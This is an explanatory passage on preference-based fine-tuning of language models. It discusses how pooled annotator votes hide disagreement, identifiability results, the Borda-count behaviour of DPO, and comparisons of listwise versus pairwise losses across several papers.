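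On Anthropic's helpfulness data with no added bias, distilling a single reward model had no measurable advantage over DPO. It won 48.2 per cent of comparisons, lost 48.2 per cent and tied the rest. The ensemble won 49.7 per cent and lost 46.9 per cent.

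## What pooled votes hide about disagreement

Unlike ratings and strength labels, which describe how one judge sees a pair, a preference probability describes a whole group, and very different groups can have the same probability. If A beats B in 53 per cent of judgements, everyone may be close to indifferent, or 53 per cent of people may always prefer A while the rest always prefer B. Preference datasets often omit who gave each label, and the DPO loss doesn't use that information anyway, so DPO trains the same way on both groups. RLHF can't distinguish them either. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that RLHF's outcome depends on the training data only through the label frequencies for each question.

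### Iced coffee and hot coffee

Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two annotators, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot coffee, comparing coffees served at random temperatures. On a temperature scale from −10 to 10, the iced-coffee drinker's implicit preference distribution had a narrow peak at −2.5, and the hot-coffee drinker's had a broader one at 2.5. The hot-coffee drinker judged 60 per cent of the pairs. The dataset recorded the two temperatures and the winner, but not which annotator had chosen it.

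The researchers then fitted a model that assumed a single annotator following the Luce choice rule. The fitted distribution put its probability between the two peaks, on lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes.

A model can recover two peaks from one judge who likes both iced and hot coffee. When a coffee at −2.5 competes with a lukewarm one at 0, that judge picks the lukewarm cup only about 2 per cent of the time. If the votes come from two drinkers instead, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot, the lukewarm cup wins 60 per cent of the time, because the hot-coffee drinker almost always picks it as the closer to hot.

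In a similar experiment with sentences, one simulated annotator preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other preferred sentences of 30 to 50. The researchers picked one annotator at random to judge each pair. The resulting model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either of the models that simulated the annotators. When a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences judged every pair, the model learned to write both. In these experiments, the researchers fitted the Luce rule directly instead of using the DPO loss, but DPO also assumes one set of scores for everyone.

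Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two tastes in coffee without knowing who had made each choice, by fitting a mixture of two models to the pooled comparisons. Each model fit one peak. The same approach failed on the sentences, and it requires the developer to know the number of groups in advance.

### Opposite tastes that cancel out

For some combinations of tastes, no method can separate the groups, no matter how many anonymous pairs it has. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, describe each response by a list of features, such as relevance and style. Each user has a taste vector β (unrelated to DPO's β parameter) that gives each feature a weight. A response's score for that user is the weighted sum of its features.

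Suppose half of the users have tastes β and the other half have exactly opposite tastes, −β. If two responses differ in score by s for the first half, they differ by −s for the second half. The pooled preference probability is

½σ(s) + ½σ(−s) = ½,

because σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s). Every pair splits 50–50, whether the two halves disagree mildly or violently, and a population with no preferences at all would produce the same data.

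Opposite tastes partly cancel in the pooled votes even when the two groups differ in size. If 60 per cent of users have tastes β and 40 per cent have −β, the pooled votes match those of a population in which 20 per cent have tastes β and 80 per cent are indifferent.

However, the proof shows only that some populations are impossible to recover. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers two groups, each following its own Bradley–Terry model over the same five or more responses. It shows that exact preference probabilities for all pairs determine both groups' scores and sizes, with exceptions that have probability zero if tastes are chosen at random. These exceptions include groups with exactly opposite tastes.

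Counting the unknowns helps to explain why the theorem starts at five responses. With five responses, each of the two groups has four free scores, and the groups' relative size adds a ninth unknown. Five responses form ten pairs, which in principle provide enough information. With four responses, as in the running example, there are seven unknowns and only six pairs. Developers rarely have even one accurate preference probability for a prompt, let alone ten. The theorem also doesn't cover three or more groups.

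### Why a third option helps

Chidambaram and colleagues address this problem by having users choose the best of three responses. Suppose the three responses have scores of 2, 0 and −2 for half the users and −2, 0 and 2 for the rest. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the first half choose them with probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the rest choose them with the same probabilities in reverse order.

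| Population | First response | Middle response | Last response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed halves | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Everyone indifferent | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The middle response ties with each of the others in pairs but wins only 12 per cent of the time in a three-way choice, so the pairwise results don't show how rarely it is the first choice.

Choices from one set of three responses still don't show whether a population is divided. The shares 0.44, 0.12 and 0.44 would also fit a united population that likes the first and third responses equally and the second one less. In a direct comparison, that population would prefer the first response to the second 79 per cent of the time, while a population of opposed halves would split evenly. A developer needs choices from varied sets of responses to tell the two populations apart.

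A series expansion shows what a third option adds. If two responses differ in score by a small amount z, a user picks the better one with probability

σ(z) = 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 + …

The series has no z² term or any other even power. Averaging over users therefore reveals the mean of z but not the mean of z², which measures how widely tastes spread. With three responses scored z, 0 and 0, the probability of choosing the first is

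1/3 + 2z/9 + z²/27 + …,

and the mean of z² now affects the votes.

The theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues rely on comes from economics, where Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved it for consumers' choices. It says that unlimited users, each making one choice, determine the whole distribution of tastes, provided that scores are linear in the features and choices follow the Plackett–Luce formula. It also requires that:

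- each user chooses among at least three options;
- tastes are independent of the options shown;
- the options' features can take any value in a region around zero;
- the distribution of tastes meets Carleman's condition, Σ mₗ^(−1/l) = ∞, where mₗ is the average of the taste vector's length raised to the power l.

Carleman's condition limits how fast the averages mₗ can grow, so that no two different distributions share all of them. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions meet it. The requirement on features is harder to satisfy with language, because a developer can't vary a response's helpfulness or style continuously and independently. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open whether the result extends beyond linear rewards.

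Even when the conditions hold, estimating the distribution may take a lot of data. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that identification of this distribution's quantiles is "necessarily irregular". This means that four times as much data, which would normally halve the error of an estimate, reduces it by less than half.

### Sorting annotators into types

Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, a training method that replaces the continuous range of tastes with a fixed number of annotator types. It keeps one policy for each type and repeats two steps. It first estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, based on how well each policy predicts that person's choices. It then trains every policy on all the data with a DPO-style loss, weighting each annotator's choices by the probability that the annotator belongs to that policy's type.

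Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, and each choice a particular annotator makes has probability 0.9 under the first type's policy and 0.3 under the second's. The probability that this annotator belongs to the first type is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 after one choice and 0.96 after three. The method can use three-way choices, but it also benefits from knowing which choices came from the same person.

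In one experiment, each simulated user made only one choice, so the method could not combine several answers from one person. The users picked phrases that suited their personality, such as "act wild and crazy". Thirty per cent had one personality, 30 per cent had its opposite, and 40 per cent had an unrelated one. The table shows how often the best policy for each personality identified the preferred phrase.

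| Method | Personality (%) | Its opposite (%) | Unrelated personality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate DPO policies, personalities known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Adding a third option improved accuracy for the two opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but it remained far below the accuracy possible when the researchers knew everyone's personality. For the unrelated personality, ordinary DPO was more accurate than EM-DPO. Comparing two options with three also doesn't isolate the effect of identifiability, because a choice among three options contains more information than a choice between two, even when everyone has the same tastes.

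The other experiment used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each simulated user answered 32 questions, and EM-DPO trained on two-way choices. It was more accurate than a single DPO policy for Britain and Pakistan but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, and the averages were almost equal, at 73.5 and 73.0 per cent. For all four countries, EM-DPO produced larger reward gaps than the single policy, and larger even than policies trained with the users' countries known. But larger gaps are not necessarily better when people within a country disagree.

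### Noise, lasting disagreement and forced ties

The two-group and three-way theorems both assume a particular kind of noise in people's choices. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) drop that assumption and ask what a split vote alone can show. A 50–50 split could mean that each person answers at random, that half firmly prefer one response and half the other, or that nobody has a preference but everyone has to pick one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) supports the last possibility, arguing that annotators sometimes give answers without having a preference.

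Saravanan and colleagues score a preference for the first response as +1, a preference for the second as −1 and no preference as 0. They then define three quantities for each pair:

- μ, the average score over all people and answers;
- τ, the variance between people's own long-run averages, which measures lasting disagreement;
- α, the share of answers that express no preference.

If people without a preference toss a fair coin when the form makes them choose, the first response wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. Anonymous votes therefore reveal μ. They leave open every combination of α and τ that satisfies

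α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.533, so μ is 0.067 and as many as 93 per cent of the answers could be forced ties. A beats D with probability 0.889, but even this clear lead could come from 78 per cent genuine preferences for A and 22 per cent coin tosses.

Two changes to the questionnaire resolve the ambiguity. A developer can ask the same person the same question twice, and can offer an option to abstain. An evenly split pair would then give these results:

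| Cause of the split | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | People abstain when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Lasting disagreement | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced ties | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking people the same question again measures lasting disagreement, because the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which people contradict their own earlier answers is exactly τ/2. Two randomly chosen people disagree about A against B 49.8 per cent of the time, so if people contradicted themselves 20 per cent of the time, τ would be about 0.60. Repeated questions can't distinguish people who answer at random from people forced to choose between options they consider equal, since both contradict themselves equally often, but letting people abstain can distinguish them.

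These causes call for different responses from the developer. Random answers justify collecting more votes and averaging them, lasting disagreement may justify separate policies for different users, and forced ties suggest asking a better question. In synthetic tests, Saravanan and colleagues tried to choose between these actions for pairs with identical vote shares. A rule that used only anonymous votes did little better than guessing. A rule that also used repeats and abstentions was reliable, with at most 64 repeated questions and 64 answers with an abstain option for each pair.

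The method assumes that a person's two answers are independent draws from the same tendencies, but real annotators may not meet this assumption. Someone who remembers the earlier answer may repeat it, which would make noise look like lasting disagreement. A habit of always choosing the same response when undecided would have the same effect. Even a correct estimate of τ doesn't explain why people differ. They may have different values or have understood the instructions differently.

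### How DPO counts mixed votes

DPO scores all responses on one scale, even when annotators of different types have different preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that with unlimited data, DPO's implicit rewards rank responses by Borda count, which here means the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative. The proof adapts a result from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023).

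This is because the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's overall win rate, as they did for the voting cycles. A higher score gives a response a higher predicted win rate against a random alternative, so the response with the higher actual win rate must have the higher score.

If everyone has the same scores, the Borda count puts responses in the order of those scores. With mixed types, it can depend on which other responses the developer includes. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups judge responses M and N, and the developer then adds a third response, V. Each group follows the Bradley–Terry model with these rewards:

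| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| N | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| V | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Before V is added, Group 1 prefers M to N 99.3 per cent of the time, and Group 2 does so 0.2 per cent of the time. N therefore wins 50.2 per cent of the pooled votes, and it also has the higher average reward.

Both groups prefer M to V, so M beats V with probability 0.857. Group 1 prefers V to N, however, so N beats V with probability only 0.634. Suppose the developer draws alternatives evenly from all three responses, with a response drawn against itself counting as half a win. The Borda counts are then

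M: (0.5 + 0.498 + 0.857)/3 = 0.62,
N: (0.5 + 0.502 + 0.634)/3 = 0.55.

M now ranks above N, although nobody changed their mind about either response and V is nobody's favourite. N still beats both M and V head to head, so a voting cycle did not cause the change.

The reversal has a large effect on the trained policy. With a uniform reference policy and β again set to 0.1, DPO produces N 52 per cent of the time when the data contain only M and N. After the developer adds V and collects the same number of comparisons for each pair, M's best-fitting score is 0.32 higher than N's, and DPO produces M 96 per cent of the time. A policy that maximised the average reward with the same penalty would produce N about 99 per cent of the time in both cases.

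M isn't obviously the worse choice, since its lowest reward is 3, while N leaves Group 1 with a reward of 1. The problem is that M wins because of an unrelated decision about which responses to compare. In a variant where V has a reward of 4 for both groups, raising V's share of the sampled responses from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the ranking of M and N, and more labels would not fix this.

To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20 per cent) and the top answer for 136 of those. The rewards were estimates, and nobody compared the answers in pairs, so these figures may not apply to a language model's responses.

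The Borda count also explains the lukewarm coffee. If the alternatives are spread evenly over the temperature scale, a coffee at 1.25, between the two favourites, beats a random alternative about 78 per cent of the time. The hot favourite at 2.5 wins about 75 per cent of the time and the iced favourite at −2.5 about 69 per cent. Each drinker prefers the compromise to most other temperatures, so it gets more votes in total than a cup that one drinker loves and the other dislikes.

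### Why the average reward is out of reach

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for everyone should maximise the average reward across users. They prove that anonymous preference pairs aren't enough even to rank responses by that average. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer one response by 0.5, while 10 per cent find it offensive and prefer the other by 10.5. The first response wins 56 per cent of the votes, although its average reward is lower by 0.6. If everyone instead preferred the first response by 0.24, the vote would be the same, but the first response would have the higher average reward.

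The proof allows any combination of rewards. Chidambaram and colleagues' linear model offers a way around it in principle, because the z/4 term in the two-option series gives the average taste when responses are almost identical. But votes on such pairs are so close to 50–50 that measuring the difference would take a very large number of labels.

If a developer can collect one label from every annotator type on each pair, they can keep only the pairs on which all types agree. When types vote independently, the odds that a unanimous vote favors one response over the other are the product of the odds within each type. The log-odds are therefore the sum of the types' reward differences. Dividing by the number of types gives the average difference, which is the gap that DPO should learn.

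For M and N, the groups agree in only 0.9 per cent of cases, but N wins 73 per cent of those. That gives log-odds of 1, twice N's average advantage of 0.5. The method recovers the right answer but discards 99 per cent of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct loss of this kind that yields the right policy must also discard all disagreements.

The researchers tested the method by training Llama 3 8B on conversation data relabelled by three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The policy's implicit rewards agreed with the average reward on 71.7 per cent of test pairs, compared with 67.4 per cent for DPO with anonymous labels. The test understated how much data the method needs, because they kept drawing votes for each pair until all three types agreed.

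An alternative that uses all the data is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores, and relabel the pairs for DPO. This requires training several models and having enough information to assign labels to types.

### Extra responses and linked answers

Showing annotators more responses per question can reveal some of the same information as tracking who the annotators are. Someone who chooses the best of three responses expresses two preferences, and the developer knows that both came from the same person. Three-way choices can therefore reveal a mix of tastes even when annotators are anonymous. Splitting a ranking into anonymous pairs loses the link between those preferences.

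Three-way choices can't establish that users' tastes last. If every user switched at random between β and −β from day to day, the choices would still split 0.44, 0.12 and 0.44, the same as for two permanently opposed halves. The difference matters because separate policies would help the opposed halves but not people whose tastes keep changing. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would have to return to the same people on another day.

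An annotator's answers can be linked without identifying the person, by giving each annotator a random number. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied two-way comparisons can determine one person's tastes, but the number needed grows with the number of features. A smaller amount of linked data can still improve training. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much rewards vary between people, and correct the DPO loss for that variation. In a small simulation with three groups, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

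Knowing the groups doesn't settle what a shared policy should do. Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses by sharing a policy instead of having its own. On the opinion polls, their method reduced the largest regret to 1.73, from 3.18 for ordinary DPO. In the example of M and N, if we ignore the penalty for leaving the reference policy, always answering N gives the highest average reward but leaves Group 1 with a regret of 5. Answering M 45 per cent of the time and N 55 per cent reduces the largest regret to 2.7 but slightly lowers the average reward.

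## Whether soft and listwise targets train better models

Sorting annotators into types takes data that most developers don't have, but many preference datasets already contain scores and rankings. A developer can use these to train on a whole candidate set instead of on a winner and a loser. Researchers have compared the two approaches many times, but they often changed several other things at once.

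### From scores to a target

Developers usually turn scores into a soft target with a softmax, which gives each response a probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). If a judge rates four responses 5, 5, 4 and 2, a temperature of 1 gives a target of 0.41, 0.41, 0.15 and 0.02. A temperature of 0.25 gives 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 and almost zero. Both targets preserve the tie for first place, which a winner-and-loser label would break. But the developer chooses the temperature, so these probabilities are not estimates of what share of judges would pick each response.

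The Plackett–Luce loss can use a ranking without scores directly, but some data have no full ranking either. For example, a program that checks answers to mathematics problems sorts them into correct and incorrect, with no order inside either group. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) criticises listwise methods for assuming a strict ranking and proposes GraphDPO, which trains on a graph of preferences instead. GraphDPO beat pairwise DPO and listwise baselines on two mathematics tests and one programming test.

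In a listwise cross-entropy, each training step pushes a response's log-probability up or down in proportion to β(pᵢ − qᵢ), where pᵢ is its target probability and qᵢ is its current share of the candidate set. At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so each of four responses has a share of 0.25. The table shows the first push on each response in the running example, without the factor β. The last two rows use the single ranking A, B, C, D.

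| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot target on A | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Judges' shares as a soft target | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Plackett–Luce | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| DPO averaged over all six pairs | +0.25 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.25 |

The one-hot target pushes B down as hard as D, although 35 per cent of judges think B is the best response. The other three losses push B up. Plackett–Luce pushes D down hardest because D loses at every step of the ranking. Only when the judges' shares are the targets do the pushes fade to zero at finite gaps.

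### Four criteria in one target

Sun and colleagues' method, λ-DPO, applies the listwise cross-entropy to several criteria at once. UltraFeedback contains four ratings of each response, which Sun and colleagues label helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and fluency (the dataset's own name for the remaining criterion is truthfulness). They form a target p⁽ᵏ⁾ for each criterion k and mix the four with weights λₖ that add up to 1:

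pᵢ = Σₖ λₖ pᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾.

Suppose there were only two criteria, helpfulness and honesty. Helpfulness gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, and honesty gives them 0.10, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05. Weighting the two equally produces a target of 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. Sun and colleagues don't state how they convert ratings into probabilities, so it is unclear how sharp their own targets were.

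The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks for four models trained on UltraFeedback with λ-DPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a pairwise method that doesn't use a reference policy.

| Model | SimPO (%) | DPO (%) | λ-DPO (%) | Gain over DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.65 | 43.69 | 46.23 | 2.54 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 36.83 | 36.84 | 39.95 | 3.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.23 | 58.44 | 63.26 | 4.82 |
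| Qwen2 7B | 60.29 | 60.52 | 61.49 | 0.97 |

λ-DPO has the highest average on every model, but the benchmarks have little to do with the preferences in the training data. MMLU, ARC and MathQA test academic knowledge, school science and mathematics. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, WSC273 for the noun that a pronoun refers to, and TruthfulQA for answers that avoid common misconceptions. All six have fixed correct answers, and no judge compares one piece of writing with another. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark accuracy is only a proxy for alignment.

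They say the gains are largest on TruthfulQA and WSC273, which they consider sensitive to alignment. On three of the four models, however, scores rose more on ARC than on TruthfulQA. WSC273 has only 273 questions, so the 3.66-point gain that two of the models made amounts to ten more correct answers. For Llama 3 8B, ARC and WSC273 together account for almost four-fifths of the improvement.

The paper also gives no scores for the models before preference training, so readers can't tell whether DPO improved them, harmed them or hardly changed them. It may have hardly changed the small ones, since Llama 3.2 1B has exactly the same MMLU and TruthfulQA scores after DPO as after SimPO, which uses a different loss. If neither pairwise method changed the model much, λ-DPO may have done better simply by changing it more.

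An ablation on Llama 3.2 1B shows how much of the gain over DPO could come from mixing criteria. When trained on one criterion at a time, the model averaged between 45.53 and 45.78 per cent. Training on a single criterion therefore produces 72 to 82 per cent of the gain, and mixing can explain at most the remainder. The single-criterion gain could come from the soft target, from training on four responses per prompt instead of two, or from stronger updates.

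Even the smaller part is hard to attribute to mixing. The four single-criterion models are within 1 point of one another on each of the six benchmarks, but the mixed model falls outside their range on all of them. It is better on MMLU, TruthfulQA and WSC273, and worse on ARC, HellaSwag and MathQA. The mixed loss is the average of the four single-criterion losses, so its model should resemble the other four. Chance variation between runs could produce this pattern, and Sun and colleagues report no repeated runs.

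### One policy for every trade-off

Sun and colleagues claim that a single λ-DPO model holds a continuous range of trade-offs, so that a developer can adjust λ after training without changing the model's parameters. The loss as they write it doesn't support this. In one version of the training procedure they draw λ at random, which gives

L = −E_λ[ Σᵢ Σₖ λₖ pᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ log qᵢ ].

The policy receives the prompt but not λ, so log qᵢ is the same for every draw of λ and only the weights need averaging. If all weightings are equally likely, each λₖ averages 1/4, and the expected loss is an ordinary cross-entropy with the equal mixture as its target. Training on random trade-offs then differs from training on the average trade-off only in having some extra noise.

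In the two-criterion example, the best policy treats A and B alike, and the developer has no setting to make it favour honesty. A model could learn a range of trade-offs if it received λ as an input, perhaps in the prompt. Sun and colleagues train a separate model for each weighting in their ablation, and do not test whether one model's answers change with λ.

They also tried a scheduler that draws promising weightings more often. To predict which weightings were promising, they fitted a polynomial with 15 coefficients to only five benchmark averages, the four single-criterion averages and the equal-mixture average. They then evaluated the scheduler on the same benchmarks they had used to tune it.

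The scheduler raised the average from 46.23 to 46.82 per cent, mostly through a gain of 3.15 points on ARC. But it drew from ten weightings whose averages are about 0.20, 0.23, 0.32 and 0.25, close to the equal mixture. Two nearly identical targets therefore produced models more than 3 points apart on ARC, so differences of that size elsewhere in the results may also be due to chance.

### Lists and pairs from the same responses

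A fair test of whether lists train better models than pairs has to give both methods the same responses and labels. Early results with listwise losses were mixed. *LiPO* (2024) applied ranking losses from search engine research and found that the Plackett–Luce version of DPO did no better than the pairwise version. A listwise softmax loss, the type that λ-DPO later used, was not competitive. According to the paper, this is because the softmax loss works best when few items have positive labels, as with clicks on search results, whereas most responses sampled from a language model are plausible.

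The best method in that comparison, LiPO-λ (its λ is unrelated to Sun and colleagues' weights), starts from a measure of ranking quality called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Each response contributes

(2^ψ − 1) / log₂(rank + 1),

where ψ is its label and its rank is its place when the model's implicit rewards put the responses in order. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives NDCG. If the judges' shares serve as the labels in the running example, a model that orders the responses correctly scores 1. Swapping A and B lowers the score to 0.97, while swapping A and D lowers it to 0.72.

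LiPO-λ, the most successful listwise method in *LiPO*, is a weighted sum of pairwise losses. It applies the DPO loss to every pair in the list and weights each pair by how much swapping its two responses would change the total. When the model ranks the responses correctly, the pair A–D gets almost ten times the weight of A–B, which restores some of the difference in strength that hard labels leave out.

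*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) introduces PPA, a method that trains on a smooth approximation of NDCG. The paper compares PPA with other losses on the same lists of eight responses used in its study of pair selection, with the same reward model labelling the responses for every method. The table shows win rates against the models before preference training, averaged over four tests. The Mistral results come from the preprint, which uses an earlier name for PPA.

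| Loss | Qwen2 0.5B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 57.1 | 67.4 |
| DPO, all pairs | 58.7 | 78.3 |
| SLiC, a pairwise loss with a fixed margin | 59.7 | 79.3 |
| Weighted pairs, as in LiPO-λ | 58.8 | 80.7 |
| Plackett–Luce | 58.2 | 79.4 |
| ApproxNDCG, another approximation of NDCG | 58.5 | 77.5 |
| PPA | 60.2 | 80.9 |

(For ApproxNDCG on Qwen2, the published average is 59.33, but the four scores behind it average 58.54.)

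On Mistral, PPA beats all-pairs DPO by less than 3 points, a much smaller gain than DPO gets from using all pairs instead of one. Plackett–Luce does slightly worse than all-pairs DPO on one model and slightly better on the other, and ApproxNDCG does worse on both. The lists clearly contain useful information, but DPO can extract most of it by training on all pairs. The paper classifies the weighted-pairs loss as pairwise in the preprint and listwise in the published version.

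PPA also beat all-pairs DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, by 1.2 to 1.7 points on three tests. In a human evaluation, 20 raters preferred PPA's responses to DPO's in 55 per cent of comparisons. The 300 comparisons were spread over three match-ups, so only about 100 were between PPA and DPO, which is too few to distinguish 55 per cent from an even split.

A more exact approximation of NDCG made the models worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because exact NDCG forces good responses with nearly equal scores into a strict order, and because it changes in steps, so the gradient is zero over much of the loss surface.

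In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) derive losses from statistical models of choice instead of ranking measures. The data can identify the best of several responses or rank the top few. Their methods outperformed the baselines on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### More responses or a better target

The gain from lists could come from seeing more responses or from a better target. Experiments in *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) help to separate these explanations. The researchers sampled responses to each prompt from several models and scored them with a reward model. For the two smaller models in their study, they kept the eight best and eight worst responses, then discarded the scores. They trained with four losses that use the whole group, and with DPO on one good and one bad response drawn at random from the group. The table shows averages over tests of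 mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

| Model | Before training (%) | DPO, one random pair (%) | All pairs (%) | Other group losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 32.0–32.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 39.0 | 48.5 | 52.0 | 50.9–51.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 59.6 | 57.5–58.8 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that training on groups consistently beats training on pairs, but on Gemma none of the four group losses had a higher average score than DPO. The gains on the Olmo models came mainly from mathematics. Outside mathematics, three of the four group losses did slightly worse than DPO on the 32-billion-parameter model. They also used mathematics tests to help choose which checkpoint to report.

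The all-pairs loss did best on both Olmo models, although it has no soft labels and no ranking within the groups. It averages the DPO loss over all 64 combinations of a good and a bad response, so its gradient is the average of the gradients that random pairs would give. Both methods use the same hard targets, but averaging over all pairs removes the noise from picking one. Leng and colleagues measured smaller and steadier gradients with all pairs than with random ones, which supports Sun and colleagues' claim that single pairs make training noisy. The result also shows that a developer can reduce the noise without a softer target.

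Other results support this conclusion. The four group losses performed about equally well. Using the best and worst responses for the DPO pair, instead of random ones, narrowed the gap between DPO and the group losses. On Olmo 3 7B, performance rose as the group grew from two responses to eight, then levelled off.

Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the good responses mattered about as much as using a group of responses. A listwise loss fixes only the ratios between the responses' probabilities. Without the added term, the implicit rewards of the good responses fell substantially under all four group losses, and several runs collapsed after initial gains. In a separate mathematics experiment, Qwen3 4B sampled new responses during training. Adding the term to DPO raised the model's average score from 43.5 to 45.7 per cent, and then switching from DPO to a group loss raised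 it to between 46.6 and 47.6 per cent.

Training on groups also takes a lot of memory. The gradient for each response depends on the scores of the others, so a simple implementation keeps the intermediate calculations for all 16 responses in memory, which exceeded the GPUs' capacity in the main experiments. Splitting the group into 64 separate pairs saves memory but requires processing 128 responses instead of 16.

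Leng and colleagues found a way to use less memory. They first run the model without storing what it would need for gradients, and use the resulting scores to calculate the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's score. They then train on the responses one at a time, with those derivatives held fixed. The gradient is exactly the same as when the whole group is processed at once, and memory use hardly grows with the size of the group. The method needs one extra pass through the model for each response.

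### Soft targets from rewards

Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO already train on groups of responses. According to *Listwise Policy Optimization*, their updates move the model toward a soft target, the softmax of the rewards divided by a temperature. GRPO's temperature is the standard deviation of the rewards. If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, its target probability is 0.77 under GRPO and 0.48 under Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

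The paper's own method, LPO, calculates this target explicitly and fits the policy to it using either cross-entropy or reverse KL divergence. Each version had higher average accuracy than the corresponding reinforcement learning method in 13 of 15 comparisons on logic, mathematics, programming and geometry. The cross-entropy version was also more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts in all 15 comparisons, and the reverse KL version was more likely to in 11. Cross-entropy heavily penalises a policy that gives very low probability to any response with a substantial target probability, so it helps preserve different ways of solving a problem.

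In another test, the researchers kept the target but fitted it with a pointwise loss, which only pushes probabilities up, and performance dropped severely. The model therefore needed to learn from the comparison between responses as well as from a soft target. But these experiments can't show whether training on lists works better than training on pairs, because every reinforcement learning baseline also used whole groups, with the same temperature as LPO.

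A study of image generation tests the softness of the target more directly. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, work with diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. The probability of a finished image is impractical to compute, so they define an implicit reward sᵢ by how much better the model removes noise from image i than the reference model does. For N images made from the same prompt, their method, Diffusion LAIR, minimises

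L = −Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ + (c/N) Σᵢ sᵢ², where wᵢ = pᵢ − 1/N.

Here pᵢ is the softmax of the images' reward scores, and c sets how strongly the loss penalizes large implicit rewards. The loss is lowest at sᵢ = N wᵢ/(2c), so every image has a finite target. If A, B, C and D were images and pᵢ their shares, the weights would be 0.15, 0.10, −0.05 and −0.20, the same as the first pushes from a soft target. With c = 1, the loss would be lowest when the gap was 0.10 for A over B and 0.70 for A over D. These gaps are proportional to the differences in share, whereas the log-odds in DPO's theory would give gaps of 0.13 and 2.08.

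Wang and colleagues grouped images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between images, and rescored them all with a reward model called PickScore. On GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects, colours and quantities, the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 51.4 per cent after listwise training, 43.3 after pairwise DPO and 42.4 before either kind of training. For the larger Stable Diffusion XL, the corresponding scores were 59.2, 57.2 and 55.1. Most of the pairwise baselines were models that other groups had already trained and released without PickScore labels, so the differences could come from the labels as much as from the lists.

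An ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 avoids this problem by changing only the scores used in the target. The table shows ImageReward scores on one set of prompts. ImageReward is a reward model that was not used in training.

| Information in the target | ImageReward score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.17 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 0.58 |
| Winner only | 0.78 |
| Full reward scores | 0.81 |

Training on the winner alone produced 95 per cent of the gain from training on the full scores. Including the sizes of the score differences improved results slightly on all five quality measures. Evenly spaced ranks, which keep the whole order but distort those differences, did worse than the winner alone. For this method, at least, identifying the best image mattered far more than spreading probability over the rest.

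Rankings may still help when they come from people. *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* combines users' feedback on images into ranked lists and trains on them with the Plackett–Luce loss. The resulting models consistently beat pairwise DPO baselines on image quality and agreement with preferences.

### Whether models learn the rankings they are given

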